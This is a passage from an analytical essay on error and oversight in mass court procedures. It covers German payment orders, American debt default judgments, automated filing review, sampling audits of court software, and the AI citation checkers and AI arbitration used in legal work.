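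Perfect delivery would lower the remaining errors only to 3.5%, while doubling the number of people who object would lower them to 2.3%. The second chance to object also helps somewhat. In the Bavarian figures, 6,556 of the 27,147 cases reached the ordinary court only after an enforcement order, about one for every three that got there earlier. If wrongly charged people object in the same proportions, the second chance raises *q* from 30% to about 40% and lowers the remaining errors to 3.2%. This probably overstates its effect, because second objections always reach a court and first ones often don't.

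A court can learn very little from a low objection rate about how many orders are wrong. Suppose that 90% of letters arrive and 1.35% of all orders draw a justified objection. Perhaps 1.5% of orders are wrong and everyone who receives a wrong one objects, which leaves 0.15% of all orders wrong and unchallenged. But the objection rate would be the same if 15% were wrong and only one in ten people who received a wrong order objected, which would leave 13.65%. To distinguish between these cases, the court would have to contact a random sample of people who did not object and check what they actually owed.

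Debtors are also better at spotting some errors than others. Most people know whether they ordered a sofa, but far fewer know whether a debt is too old to enforce, whether the firm demanding payment bought the debt, or how much a collection agency may add in fees. For errors like these, *q* may be close to zero even among people who read every letter.

At the four minutes a file that Los Angeles court attorneys spend on default judgments, reading North Rhine-Westphalia's 1.8 million cases would take about 120,000 hours a year, or 75 people working 1,600 hours each. At the slower pace of the researchers who audited the Los Angeles files, it would take about 265 people. A large state could afford that, but the reviewers would currently have nothing to read, because creditors send no documents. There is also pressure to employ fewer staff. Bavaria's state auditor, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof,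 has criticised the payment-order court there for employing more people than courts in other states while more of the work became fully electronic.

### Default judgments in American debt cases

American courts get a similar result from a procedure that looks much more protective. A creditor has to file a full complaint, and in many courts a person looks at the file before judgment. But Marcus and colleagues estimate that about 70% of debt cases still end in default judgment. The Stuttgart court's enforcement orders amount to about two-thirds of its cases. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different debts and different people, but it gives no reason to think that an easy objection form by itself gets most people to respond.

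Contesting a claim is harder for an American defendant. A German recipient can object by ticking a box, while a defendant in a California court must file a formal answer and pay a fee of more than $200 in a small case, unless the court waives it. Some defendants with a good defence probably give up at that point.

Service is also weaker in American courts, which mostly rely on the process server's own affidavit, whereas in Germany the court sends the order and a postal worker records the delivery. In *Sykes v. Mel S. Harris*, a class action in New York, the records showed process servers claiming hundreds of times to have been in two or more places at once. New York's attorney general had already sued in 2009 to have about 100,000 default judgments thrown out because of one delivery company's false affidavits. Fraud like this lowers *s* in the formula, and no improvement to the objection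 form can make up for it.

Several states have responded by making the plaintiff prove more before a default judgment:

- California has required debt buyers to file authenticated business records since 2014.
- Massachusetts has made plaintiffs in many consumer debt cases verify the defendant's address since 2019.
- New York's Consumer Credit Fairness Act of 2021 requires sworn evidence of the debt and of each sale of it. The court also mails its own notice to the defendant, and it cannot enter a default if the post office returns that notice as undeliverable.

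Rules like these lower *e*, so they protect people who never respond, which a right to object cannot do. In the earlier example, halving the share of wrong orders from 5% to 2.5% would halve the errors that remain, to about 1.8%. To get the same result from objections alone, the share of wrongly charged people who object would have to rise from 30% to 71%, and no known letter persuades that many people to object.

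Proof rules still need someone to apply them. California has some of the strictest, and a court attorney had looked at each file in Los Angeles, yet 4% of the default judgments there should have been refused. A program could check whether the required documents are there, but not whether the creditor's records are accurate.

### Could a program convict someone?

In England and Wales, the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 lets an adult accused of certain offences that do not carry imprisonment plead guilty online and accept an automatic conviction and fixed penalty without a magistrate. Ministers have to approve each offence in regulations. The government named travelling without a train or tram ticket and fishing without a licence as the first candidates, but the courts do not appear to have convicted anyone this way yet.

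Unlike the German procedure, this one does not automatically convict people who stay silent. The accused has to choose the automatic route, so someone who never opens the letter stays outside it. A court can also later set aside an unjust conviction. The danger is that innocent people will plead guilty to be rid of the matter. A fixed fine can look better than a hearing in three months, particularly to someone who has not been told how a criminal record might affect a job application.

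People who ignore the letter will instead face the single justice procedure, which the courts already use heavily. One magistrate, advised by a lawyer, decides the case on paper. The accused has 21 days to respond, and if they don't, the magistrate can convict them on the prosecutor's documents. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate ruled that train companies had used this procedure for fare offences to which it did not apply, and about 74,000 convictions were void. A magistrate had been responsible for each one. Most people accused under this procedure never reply, and those who do are unlikely to ask whether the prosecutor chose the right kind of hearing, so a right to object is a poor way to find legal faults that the accused has no reason to suspect.

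### When is the design defensible?

A provisional order is easiest to defend when a mistake would do little harm and the person can stop the order with almost no effort. Germany meets most of the conditions for defending such an order, but none of them fully.

| Condition | What Germany does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm | Orders cover only money, which a court can order the creditor to repay | Collection can begin before the time for the second objection has run out |
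| Verified service | A postal worker records delivery, and the first order cannot go out by public notice | A letter left in the letterbox counts as delivered, and the enforcement order can go out by public notice |
| Plain notice | The order warns that no court has checked the claim | It is in German, in legal language |
| Free and effortless objection | No fee, no reasons and a ready-made form | Losing the lawsuit that may follow costs much more |
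| Second chance | Two more weeks after the enforcement order | The second letter usually goes to the same address as the first |
| No loss of liberty or housing | A landlord cannot use the procedure to evict a tenant | Garnishment can take the rent money, and a court can detain a debtor who refuses to disclose their assets |

The first gap is the easiest to close. If collection had to wait until the second objection period ended, creditors would wait two more weeks on claims that have often been unpaid for months. German law protects a basic amount of wages from garnishment, but debtors normally have to request the same protection for a bank balance, so they need to know about the order.

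Under European consumer law, the ease of objecting can affect whether a procedure is lawful. *Profi Credit Polska* (2018) concerned a Polish procedure in which a lender could use a promissory note to get a payment order without the court seeing the loan agreement. The consumer had two weeks to object, had to give reasons and evidence, and had to pay three-quarters of the court fee. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a procedure is unlawful if there is a significant risk that consumers will not object. Germany's procedure compares well because it requires no reasons and no fee. But the Court's test depends on what consumers are likely to do, so a simple form would be a weak answer if most wrongly charged Germans turned out not to object.

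The condition about housing and liberty should probably be the strictest, because losing either is harder to reverse than losing money. A tenant who wins her case after an eviction still has no flat because somebody else is living in it, whereas a tenant who gets her money back after a wrong order has lost some interest and been through a lot of worry.

### People who do not answer

An average objection rate hides the people the design serves worst. With the figures used earlier, 73% of wrong orders stand (1 − 0.27). In a group where only 5% of wrongly charged people object, 95.5% of wrong orders stand. If people who are ill, isolated or unable to read the letter make up a small part of all debtors, the court's overall figures would hardly change even if every wrong order against them stood.

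Someone who spends two months in hospital could miss the whole procedure, since the enforcement order comes after 42 days on average and becomes binding two weeks after delivery. German law lets a person who missed the second deadline through no fault of their own ask to have it reopened, normally within two weeks of recovering and within a year at most. This works well for a broken hip, where a doctor can confirm when the problem began and ended, but much less well for depression or dementia. A person who has been putting official envelopes unopened into a drawer for a year will struggle to say on which day they became able to respond.

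Language barriers are easier to deal with. The court could print one sentence on the order in the ten most common foreign languages, saying that the court has not checked the claim and that a cross in the box will stop the order. The right to object in person already helps people who cannot write German, but only if they know about it.

Fear is harder to address, because some of it is reasonable. The court fee for a payment order is half the standard fee, while the fee for a full lawsuit is three times the standard fee. A person who objects and then loses may therefore owe six times the payment order fee, plus the cost of the other side's lawyer. *Mahnbescheid* (2025), from the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, still advises anyone with doubts to object at once, because they can withdraw the objection later. That is sound advice for someone who can weigh the risk, but a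 person who has never been to court may see only the official seal and pay a debt they do not owe, and the court will then count the case as a success.

Others can sometimes act for people who do not object. In LG Berlin II (2026), a consumer organisation sued to stop a meal-kit company from pursuing customers for debts that allegedly did not exist, after one customer had paid for a delivery that never came. The case does not seem to have involved payment orders, but the same kind of lawsuit could be brought against a creditor that used them for false claims, and it would not depend on each customer noticing the error.

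The courts could also keep the first order as it is, since most people who receive one probably owe the money, but require more evidence before issuing an enforcement order against a consumer who has not responded at all. The creditor might have to upload the contract and a statement of the account, as American debt buyers must in the stricter states. This would give the court officer evidence to review. It would also make the procedure slower and more expensive for creditors with good claims, who would pass some of the cost on to other customers.

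## How should a court decide what people check?

Some registries no longer have a person read every filing. In Palm Beach County, Florida, 42% of filings receive no human review, and nine programs do the work of 45 full-time employees, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Artificial Intelligence in State Courts* (2025). In *On the Docket* (2025), Henry Sal, who runs AI automation at the software's supplier, Tyler Technologies, puts the volume at more than 50,000 automated documents a month and says a person reviews about half. Roughly 25,000 documents a month therefore enter the court's records unread, and the court has to choose which ones people should check.

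### How a filing reaches the docket unread

A presentation to the Texas Judicial Council, Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), describes a chain of five programs. In order, they:

1. find new envelopes (electronic submissions that can hold several documents) and lock them for automated review
2. download the documents and classify them by content and structure, for example as an answer or an affidavit
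3. extract details such as names, and compare them with what the filer typed into the online form (which exposes typing mistakes but not false statements)
4. accept the envelope, return it for correction or reject it
5. enter the documents on the docket in the clerk's own system

Staff usually get the filings the software is unsure about. Smart Cities Connect reports that in Charlotte County, also in Florida, the software then learns from their corrections. File & ServeXpress sells a product that first flags possible problems for clerks and, in a later phase, accepts or rejects filings itself under rules the court has set.

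### What does 95% accuracy mean?

The Texas software that got about 60% of its decisions right before local training now gets almost 95% right, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*, which calls this "better than human performance". It is unclear what the figure measures. The Center's longer case study describes processing time as the measure of success. Staff reviewed the software's decisions, so 95% may be how often they agreed after seeing its answer. There is still no accuracy figure for the clerks, but if they did worse than the software, the people judging it were wrong on more than one filing in 20.

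An overall accuracy rate can make a useless program look good. If 2% of filings should be returned to the filer, a program that accepted everything would be right 98% of the time without catching one bad filing. The court needs separate counts of the bad filings the program accepts and the good ones it rejects.

It also matters whether "right" refers to one detail or the whole document. If a program gets each of ten details right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only about 60% of documents will be entirely right (0.95¹⁰). Hannaford-Agor and Okazaki (2023) found a much larger gap when they compared commercial software with manual coding in *Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Civil Case Management*. The software got the first plaintiff's name right 99% of the time but the type of case only 39.2% of the time (although the count in their table, 69 of 224, is 31%). It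 extracted everything needed to put a case on the right track in only 24 of 224 cases. Current language models would do much better, but a court buying one should still ask how often it gets the whole document right.

Vendors' accuracy figures vary a good deal and remain unproven for a court until it tests them on its own filings. Tyler Technologies promises "zero mistakes" on its web page *Automated Court Document Processing Solutions*, while Sal presents 85% accuracy in one county as a success. *Humanizing Justice* (Brunette, 2024) reports 98% to 99% accuracy in Palm Beach, based on a 2018 pilot in which staff audited every document of a few types. Even at that rate, 25,000 unread documents a month would include 250 to 500 with errors.

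To compare the program fairly with people, a court would give the same few hundred filings to the program and to two clerks working separately. A third person would settle any disagreements without knowing the source of each answer.

### Which outputs come first?

Tyler Technologies' advice on where to start sorts filings by volume and complexity. Change-of-address notices are simple, as Sal says, but a wrong address can send a hearing notice to someone else's house. According to Tyler's *Vision and Control*, the Magistrate Court in Fulton County, Georgia, has automated affidavits of service, dismissals and satisfactions of judgment (records that a debtor has paid). These documents are also routine, but an affidavit of service entered in the wrong case could lead to a default judgment against a person who never received the papers.

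Harm is a better basis for ranking, and the earlier test of whether a safeguard is worth its cost can supply the order. Let *e* be the share of outputs of one kind that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that a check finds, *H* the harm one error does if it gets through, and *c* the minutes a check takes. Each minute of checking then prevents harm worth, on average,

*s × e × H / c*

*H* should be much higher for harm that the court cannot undo, such as time in jail.

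If *e* is small enough, the formula can rank even a wrongful imprisonment below a large number of misfiled letters, and *e* is usually least certain for rare outputs. The court should therefore have a fixed rule that a person checks every output that can jail someone, evict someone or end a case.

Whether a decision grants or refuses a request also matters. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) lists reviewing applications for indigency among the office's uses of AI. These applications can affect whether a person gets a public defender or has to pay court fees in advance. A wrong approval costs public money, but a wrong refusal may leave a defendant without a lawyer, so a person should check every refusal. A person should also check every rejected filing, because the filer may miss a deadline. Checking rejected filings need not take long. In one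 group of Tarrant County courts, Tyler's programs returned only 220 of 18,358 filings in a year. At the Texas average of 2.15 minutes for a clerk to process an envelope, a person could have reviewed all 220 in about eight hours.

The table shows how a court might divide 50,000 outputs a month. The numbers in each group are invented.

| Output | Number a month | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
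| Warrants, recalls and releases | 500 | All |
| Dismissals, defaults and eviction judgments | 1,500 | All |
| Rejected filings and refused fee waivers | 600 | All |
| Proofs of service and changes of address | 6,400 | 300 at random |
| All other entries | 41,000 | 300 at random |

At 2.15 minutes each, checking all 50,000 outputs would take about 1,790 hours, while this plan would take 115. The 2,600 serious outputs deserve longer checks. Spending ten minutes on each of them would raise the plan's total to about 455 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to check everything briefly.

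The court should also grade the errors it finds by severity. Worledge and colleagues found that the court should have refused 4% of the Los Angeles default judgments, that 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller sum, and that 32% had errors the plaintiff should have corrected first.

### What can a sample prove?

A sampling audit is a full check of a random selection of outputs, used to estimate the error rate of all of them. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is

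*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error in the sample more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

which is close to 3/*n* for large samples. With 300 outputs and no errors, the limit is just under 1%. That sounds reassuring, but among 50,000 entries it could still mean about 500 wrong ones. A limit of 0.1%, or 50 wrong entries, takes a sample of 2,995, which would keep a clerk busy for about 107 hours at the Texas pace.

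If the sample does contain errors, it has to be larger to support the same limit:

| Errors in the sample | Sample needed for a 1% limit | Sample needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The court has to choose a row of the table before it starts checking. If it finds an error among the first 299 and then reads another 174 in the hope of finding no more, the program gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

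A test that allows no errors is also hard for a good program to pass. A program with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail the 299-output test about 78% of the time. A good program would be more likely to pass a test that used a larger sample and allowed a few errors, but people would have to check more outputs.

The court must select files for audit at random, since files that drew complaints are not typical. Courts already use software to pick records at random for quality control, as Hannaford-Agor and Okazaki note. Like any other reviewer, the auditor should read the original document before seeing the program's answer.

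### Why small groups need their own samples

A random sample of all entries is a poor way to find errors in a rare type of entry. If 500 of the 50,000 entries are warrant recalls and 100 of those are wrong, a random sample of 300 entries will contain three recalls on average, and 55% of the time it will contain no wrong ones. The audit could therefore find no wrong recalls even though one in five leaves somebody open to arrest.

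Sampling the recalls separately works much better. If people checked 225 of the 500 recalls and found no errors, they could rule out five or more wrong recalls with 95% confidence. Checking all 500 would take only about 18 hours, so the strict rule for outputs that can jail people takes the least time to follow where sampling is least effective.

The court should also take separate samples of documents likely to confuse the software. When Hannaford-Agor and Okazaki had software process the files of 100 debt cases from Cleveland, it counted 293 different case numbers because the number's format varied between documents in the same case. Poor scans also led it to misclassify documents. Handwritten and scanned forms probably come more often from people without lawyers, so the error rate may be much higher for them even if it looks acceptable overall.

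To estimate the overall error rate from separate samples, a court has to weight each result by the size of its group. If 6% of 5,000 handwritten forms and 0.5% of the other 45,000 documents are wrong, there are 525 errors, or 1.05%. Averaging the two percentages without weighting them would give 3.25%. The court should also publish the separate figures, since handwritten forms in this example are wrong 12 times as often as the other documents.

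### Confident mistakes

The software can give each answer a confidence score, such as 0.97, and the court sets a threshold to decide which filings staff see. Answers that score above it go straight to the docket, and the others wait for a clerk.

A higher threshold reduces errors but takes more staff time. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.90 the program handles 40,000 documents alone and gets 2% wrong, which is 800 errors. At 0.98 it handles 25,000 and gets 0.5% wrong, which is 125. Clerks then spend about 540 hours reading the other 15,000 documents. If they catch everything, that is 48 minutes for each of the 675 errors avoided. That would be worthwhile to prevent a dismissal in the wrong case, but not to fix a misspelt document title. VIDIZMO, another software vendor, sensibly recommends different thresholds for different details. A wrong document type is easy to correct, but a filing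 attached to the wrong case may go unnoticed.

Scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the answers scored 0.97 are right. The court can test this by auditing a random selection of answers at each score level. Even if the program is well calibrated, about 250 of every 25,000 answers scored 0.99 would be wrong.

Calibration can also fail for a whole class of documents. In the 2023 test, the software often treated the name after "doing business as" as a second party, when it was another name for the first. A program that has learned to read the phrase that way may report high confidence every time. Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* presents as an advantage that automation "applies the same logic every time", where clerks used to differ. But if the logic is wrong, the software will repeat the error in every document of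 that kind.

Staff corrections may never reveal such a fault. If clerks see only filings with confidence scores below the threshold, their corrections provide no information about the program's errors on filings that scored higher. The random audit therefore has to include documents above the threshold.

### Looking facts up

A program can settle some questions by looking up the answer, without a confidence score. In two of the hand-coded Cleveland cases, the debtor had filed for bankruptcy, which should have paused the lawsuit, and in another, the summons had gone to the plaintiff's own address. Comparing records would expose both problems.

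The software in that test could not classify the documents well enough to make such comparisons, but newer tools can. Stanford University (2026) describes a pilot of its default-judgment assistant with the Los Angeles court. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that staff there review up to 30,000 debt default requests a year. If 4% have the most serious defects, that is up to 1,200 a year. A person should still check every request, because a default judgment ends a case, but the assistant can show the reviewer where to look. The Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* adds that the court should be able to see why the system did not flag something.

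Citations show how far lookups can go. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest that courts screen filings for citation errors on arrival or earlier. They divide the errors into five kinds:

- A database can catch a case that does not exist, or a case name that does not match its reference.
- A wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misdescribed ruling can be caught only by reading the decision.

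Databases have gaps, however. In one set of tests, 132 correct citations were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A registry that rejected every citation it could not find would punish people for citing obscure cases, so someone should look further before a missing citation is rejected.

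Liu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Code, a ready-made agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. It found only 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5, but 76.1% of its warnings were right. For every 100 errors present, it would raise about 20 false warnings, a sixth as many as GPT-5. A busy clerk might prefer Claude Code, but a judge about to sign an important order might accept GPT-5's extra false warnings to catch more errors.

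### Can one model check another?

Checking whether a real case supports an argument is harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered genuine citations and gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page or case. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. (Legal analysts agreed with the study's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the missed errors may not have been errors.)

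In one example, a page cited for a rule about reading statements in context actually discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a sentence that it attributed to the page. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with this kind of false assurance, which could easily persuade a hurried clerk.

A second language model is therefore a weak check on the first. Both have learned from similar text and may accept a statement because it sounds like the law. Buying the checker from another company may not help much, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had trouble with wrong pages. These companies have since released stronger models, but a court would have to test whether the newer models make different mistakes from the model that wrote the draft.

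An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors, though bad scans and edited quotations would cause some trouble. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. The ABA Journal describes a commercial checker that combines a database lookup with AI analysis. This division of work is sensible as long as the checker's report shows the clerk which method produced each warning.

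False alarms limit what the AI part can do. If 20 of 1,000 citations have the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag 128 good citations, at the rates Verma measured in court opinions. With stricter instructions, it would catch about 15 and wrongly flag 191.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a newer test with 3,396 claims about court decisions, includes a third answer besides "supported" and "refuted". A quarter of its claims mention something the decision never addresses, such as a plausible length of sentence. Court software also needs that third answer so it can pass such claims to a person. But half of the test's claims are false, far more than a court would normally see, so a registry could not use a good score to predict how many false alarms it would get. No court seems to have published results for a citation checker on its own filings.

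### Starting, stopping and going back to manual work

Courts that have automated filing mostly started small. Texas began with one case type. Dallas County, which handles nearly 200,000 envelopes a month, began with lower-risk filings and had clerks validate the results before it expanded, according to *How Dallas County Scaled AI Without Sacrificing Oversight* (Sal, 2026). The clerk's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, did not add automatic data entry until its document reader passed an accuracy threshold in the high 90s.

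An even safer first step is to run the program on closed cases, where its mistakes can't affect anyone. According to LAist, the Los Angeles court says it is testing an AI drafting tool only on motions that judges have already decided, although its contract also allows tests on live cases. After testing on closed cases, staff should check every live output for one case type until the program meets its error limit, before moving to sampling. The court should repeat these steps for each new case type and major software update, since an audit of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

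The court should publish the error limit for each kind of output, along with the latest audit. Sal quotes Dallas County's court technology manager, Ashley Arnold, as saying "we trust the system because we trained it". Litigants need a measured error rate because they had no part in that training. Courts already accept errors in manual processing, usually without counting them. Some people will object that a published limit of 1% openly allows 500 wrong entries in 50,000, but publishing the limit at least lets people argue that it is too high.

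The court also needs to decide in advance what error rate will return the work to clerks. It could check 100 random entries of each case type every week and suspend automation for that type if three or more are wrong. A program with a true error rate of 0.5% would be suspended by chance about once in 16 months. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the first weekly check would lead to a suspension 88% of the time. At 2%, suspension would take about three weeks on average, so the court might want a larger sample for documents where three weeks of errors would do serious damage. A single confirmed software error should be enough to suspend automation of any output that can jail someone.

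Going back to manual work requires people who can do it. In the Tarrant County courts mentioned earlier, the programs handled 13,147 envelopes in a year, which a clerk could process in about 470 hours, so going back would be easy. Palm Beach would have to replace the work of 45 full-time employees. A court that relies so heavily on automation should plan to withdraw it one case type at a time, and keep enough clerks practiced in manual processing to take over the most serious filings the same day.

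## How could case conferences and hearings be redesigned?

A court can learn from a sampling audit how often its software misfiles an address, but not whether a tenant paid her rent in March. Someone has to ask her and the landlord, usually at a case conference or a hearing, though judges can often skip the conference. Under a standing order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), Judge Eumi Lee can cancel a conference and set the timetable from the parties' written statement. Lee also requires lawyers to keep every prompt they type into a generative AI tool, so a lawyer could have to store hundreds of prompts that nobody ever asks about.

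### What judges already ask about AI

Many judges with AI rules want filers to provide a certificate. Sidley's *Current AI Usage Rules in the Most Popular Patent Infringement Case Venues* (2026) quotes orders from several federal courts. Magistrate Judge John Love of the Eastern District of Texas requires parties to disclose in each filing whether they used generative AI, which tool they used and how, and to certify that they checked the result. He presumes that a party who omits the certificate is certifying that AI prepared no part of the document. Yeary (2026) explains that a brief in the Northern District of Texas must disclose AI use on its first page, and that the judge can require the party to identify which parts were prepared with AI.

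A certificate may prompt a careful lawyer to check the citations again, but others can sign it without checking. It also doesn't help the opponent identify which of 60 citations to doubt.

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, in northern California, comes closer to using the conference for checking. He requires parties to "raise any [generative] AI-related issues" in their joint statements before the case management conference and before trial. Lawyers must also keep records that would let them identify AI-drafted passages if the court asked.

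Two Australian courts rely more on asking about AI use than on requiring certificates about it. In its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia expects everyone to be ready to tell the court which tool they used, how and why. It expects them to disclose AI use without being asked mainly for evidence, for example when AI summarised the information behind a witness's statement. The court also expects whoever is responsible for a document to have confirmed that its authorities exist and support the point, that the evidence it cites exists, and that its chronologies are accurate.

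Under the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice Direction*, issued in May 2026, a party with good software should offer to do tasks such as drafting a joint chronology if the other side would have to do them by hand. This is a sensible way to save a poorer party's time, but whoever writes the first draft chooses what goes into it, so the other side still needs time to correct it.

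### A conference that plans the checking

The most detailed terms come from an agreement between the parties' lawyers in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which authors accuse a chip company of training language models on pirated books. On 6 July 2026 a magistrate judge in northern California approved the agreement, which sets rules for using AI to decide which documents to hand over. A party that uses AI this way must name the model and its version, disclose its prompts, send any change to them within three business days, and have people confirm each decision to withhold a document as privileged. It must also check a random sample of the documents that the AI excluded, with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

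The usual formula for a two-point margin of error gives a sample of about 2,400 documents (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02²), compared with about 385 for the five-point margin common in such work. If more than 3% of the excluded documents turn out to be relevant, the two sides must meet and correct the process.

That 3% limit could still let the AI miss a large share of the relevant documents. If the AI excluded 100,000 documents, up to 3,000 of them could be relevant. If it had found 5,000 relevant documents, it would then have found only 62.5% of the total. Twigger notes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that courts have generally accepted 70% to 80%. The parties in *James* must also report the percentage of relevant documents found, and a conference could usefully set a minimum for it.

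Twigger, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, would not have agreed to these terms. The federal rules did not require them, and some courts have protected a litigant's prompts as work product (private preparation for a lawsuit). In an ordinary case, the prompts would seldom be useful enough to justify a dispute over them. A debtor who disputes a balance needs to know which payment records the creditor's program used, and would learn little from the instructions someone typed into it.

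At a planned conference, the judge would ask each side which programs produced its material and which records they used. The parties would then list the facts and sources that could change the result, and the judge would assign each one to whoever can check it most easily. For instance, a landlord can look up bank deposits in minutes, while court staff are better placed to compare two dates in the file.

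The judge would also decide how long the other side gets. None of the orders that Sidley quotes gives an opponent more time to check a longer filing. A simple rule would be

*extra days = (W − W₀) / h*

where *W* is the number of hours a proper check takes, *W₀* is the number the ordinary deadline allows for, and *h* is how many hours a day the lawyer can reasonably spend on it. At two minutes a page and five minutes a citation, 120 pages with 60 citations take nine hours. If the deadline allows for three hours and the lawyer can spare two a day, the lawyer gets three extra days.

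A defendant could exploit this rule to cause delay by filing more pages. At the same rates, a filing ten times as long would get 43 days. The judge should therefore first ask which parts the filer relies on and count only those.

### Letting the parties correct a summary

When a program summarises a case, the parties are the people most likely to notice that one of their points is missing. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, has based a confirmation step on this idea. Its AI arbitrator, launched in autumn 2025, handles two-party construction disputes argued entirely on documents, if both parties agree to use it. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility.

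The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 past awards, according to Sinnott. Both sides upload their arguments and evidence, and the program summarises them. Each party can then confirm that the program has summarised its claims and submissions correctly before they go to a human arbitrator. The program also drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, validates and signs. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that the parties do not see that draft.

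The parties can therefore correct the program's inputs but not its reasoning. If the program misreads a contract clause, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award, while reading a finished draft that may look convincing. The association does not appear to have published how often parties correct the summaries or arbitrators change the drafts. These figures would be valuable because, Dechert reports, the association plans to extend the system to other kinds of dispute.

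Having the parties confirm a summary could make it much more reliable, but the judge would still need the original documents. Suppose that a summary makes 40 statements and each independently has a 3% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then about 70%. If the parties catch 70% of the errors, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 30%.

Courts would have to adapt the step, because their litigants have not chosen to use AI and many have no lawyer. A court should not treat silence as confirmation, and a tenant who approves a summary should not lose an argument the summary omitted. The summary should also list every document the judge can see. Such a list could have alerted claimants in the English tribunals that the software was hiding their medical reports.

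### A pause before an order takes effect

In the Mississippi case, lawyers complained two days after the judge issued a restraining order that named plaintiffs who were not in the case. If he had sent both sides a draft and waited two days, those names would probably never have appeared in a binding order. The wait would have added little to the 26 days that had already passed since the hearing. English judges often send lawyers a draft judgment shortly before handing it down so that the lawyers can point out slips.

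The best length for a pause depends on how common errors are and how fast people find them. Let *e* be the share of orders with a serious error, *H* the harm one of them does, and *k* the cost of a day's delay. Suppose that the chance of someone having noticed an error after *t* days is 1 − exp(−*t*/τ), so a larger τ means slower discovery. The pause should last until another day would cost more than the errors it would catch, which happens at

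*t = τ × ln(eH / kτ)*

If τ is two days, 4% of orders are seriously wrong, and a wrong order does as much harm as 500 days of delay, the pause should be about 4.6 days. If only 0.4% are seriously wrong, the formula gives no pause.

Orders that release someone from jail or cancel a warrant should never be paused, because a delay would prolong a harm. Orders protecting someone from violence should also take effect at once, with a prompt hearing afterwards. For other orders, a pause is useful only if someone reads the draft, so a member of the court's staff would have to check it when the defendant has never appeared.

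### When should a live hearing be compulsory?

A court that decides more cases on paper needs fixed conditions that bring the parties before a judge. The table suggests four.

| What triggers the hearing | What the court needs before it holds one |
|---|---|
| A disputed fact that could change the result | A signed statement from someone who knows the fact first-hand |
| Possible loss of liberty or a home | Nothing beyond the type of case, if the person contests it |
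| A party without a lawyer | A request, which can be a tick in a box |
| A failed check | A citation nobody can find, or records that do not match |

The threshold should depend on who has the information. A tenant who writes that she paid in cash has given evidence, and a court that demanded a receipt before listening to her would have decided the dispute in advance. An accusation that the other side's video is fake is different, because anyone can make it about any video. The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a possible rule for such accusations. The accuser would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

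Hearings are valuable mainly because the judge can ask follow-up questions. They also let people fit their arguments to what the decision-maker seems to think important, as the Supreme Court noted in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Watching a witness's face is a poor way to detect lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of about 200 studies found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

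Follow-up questions are especially useful when software wrote the document. A judge can ask a litigant what paragraph 40 means, who told her about the event it describes, and whether she agrees with it. If a chatbot made the event up, she may not have known. Linna and Linna point out that training a model on more legal text does not help it decide whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. Nobody seems to have compared hearings with paper decisions in AI-drafted cases, so it is unclear how many more errors oral questioning would catch.

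AI can help judges prepare for hearings, and federal judges are already exploring its use for drafting questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). This seems one of the safer uses, since a bad question wastes little time and the witness can correct its premise.

### Machine evidence and proposed Rule 707

Sometimes a machine's output, such as a facial recognition match, is itself the evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. That test does not clearly apply to a technician who only ran the tool and printed the result. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same test to machine output that a party offers without an expert.

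The rule's first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, and most commenters found this too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that, taken literally, the term would include any computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that judges would apply it consistently. It pointed out that the committee's example of a simple instrument outside the rule, a mercury thermometer, is not a machine that generates anything.

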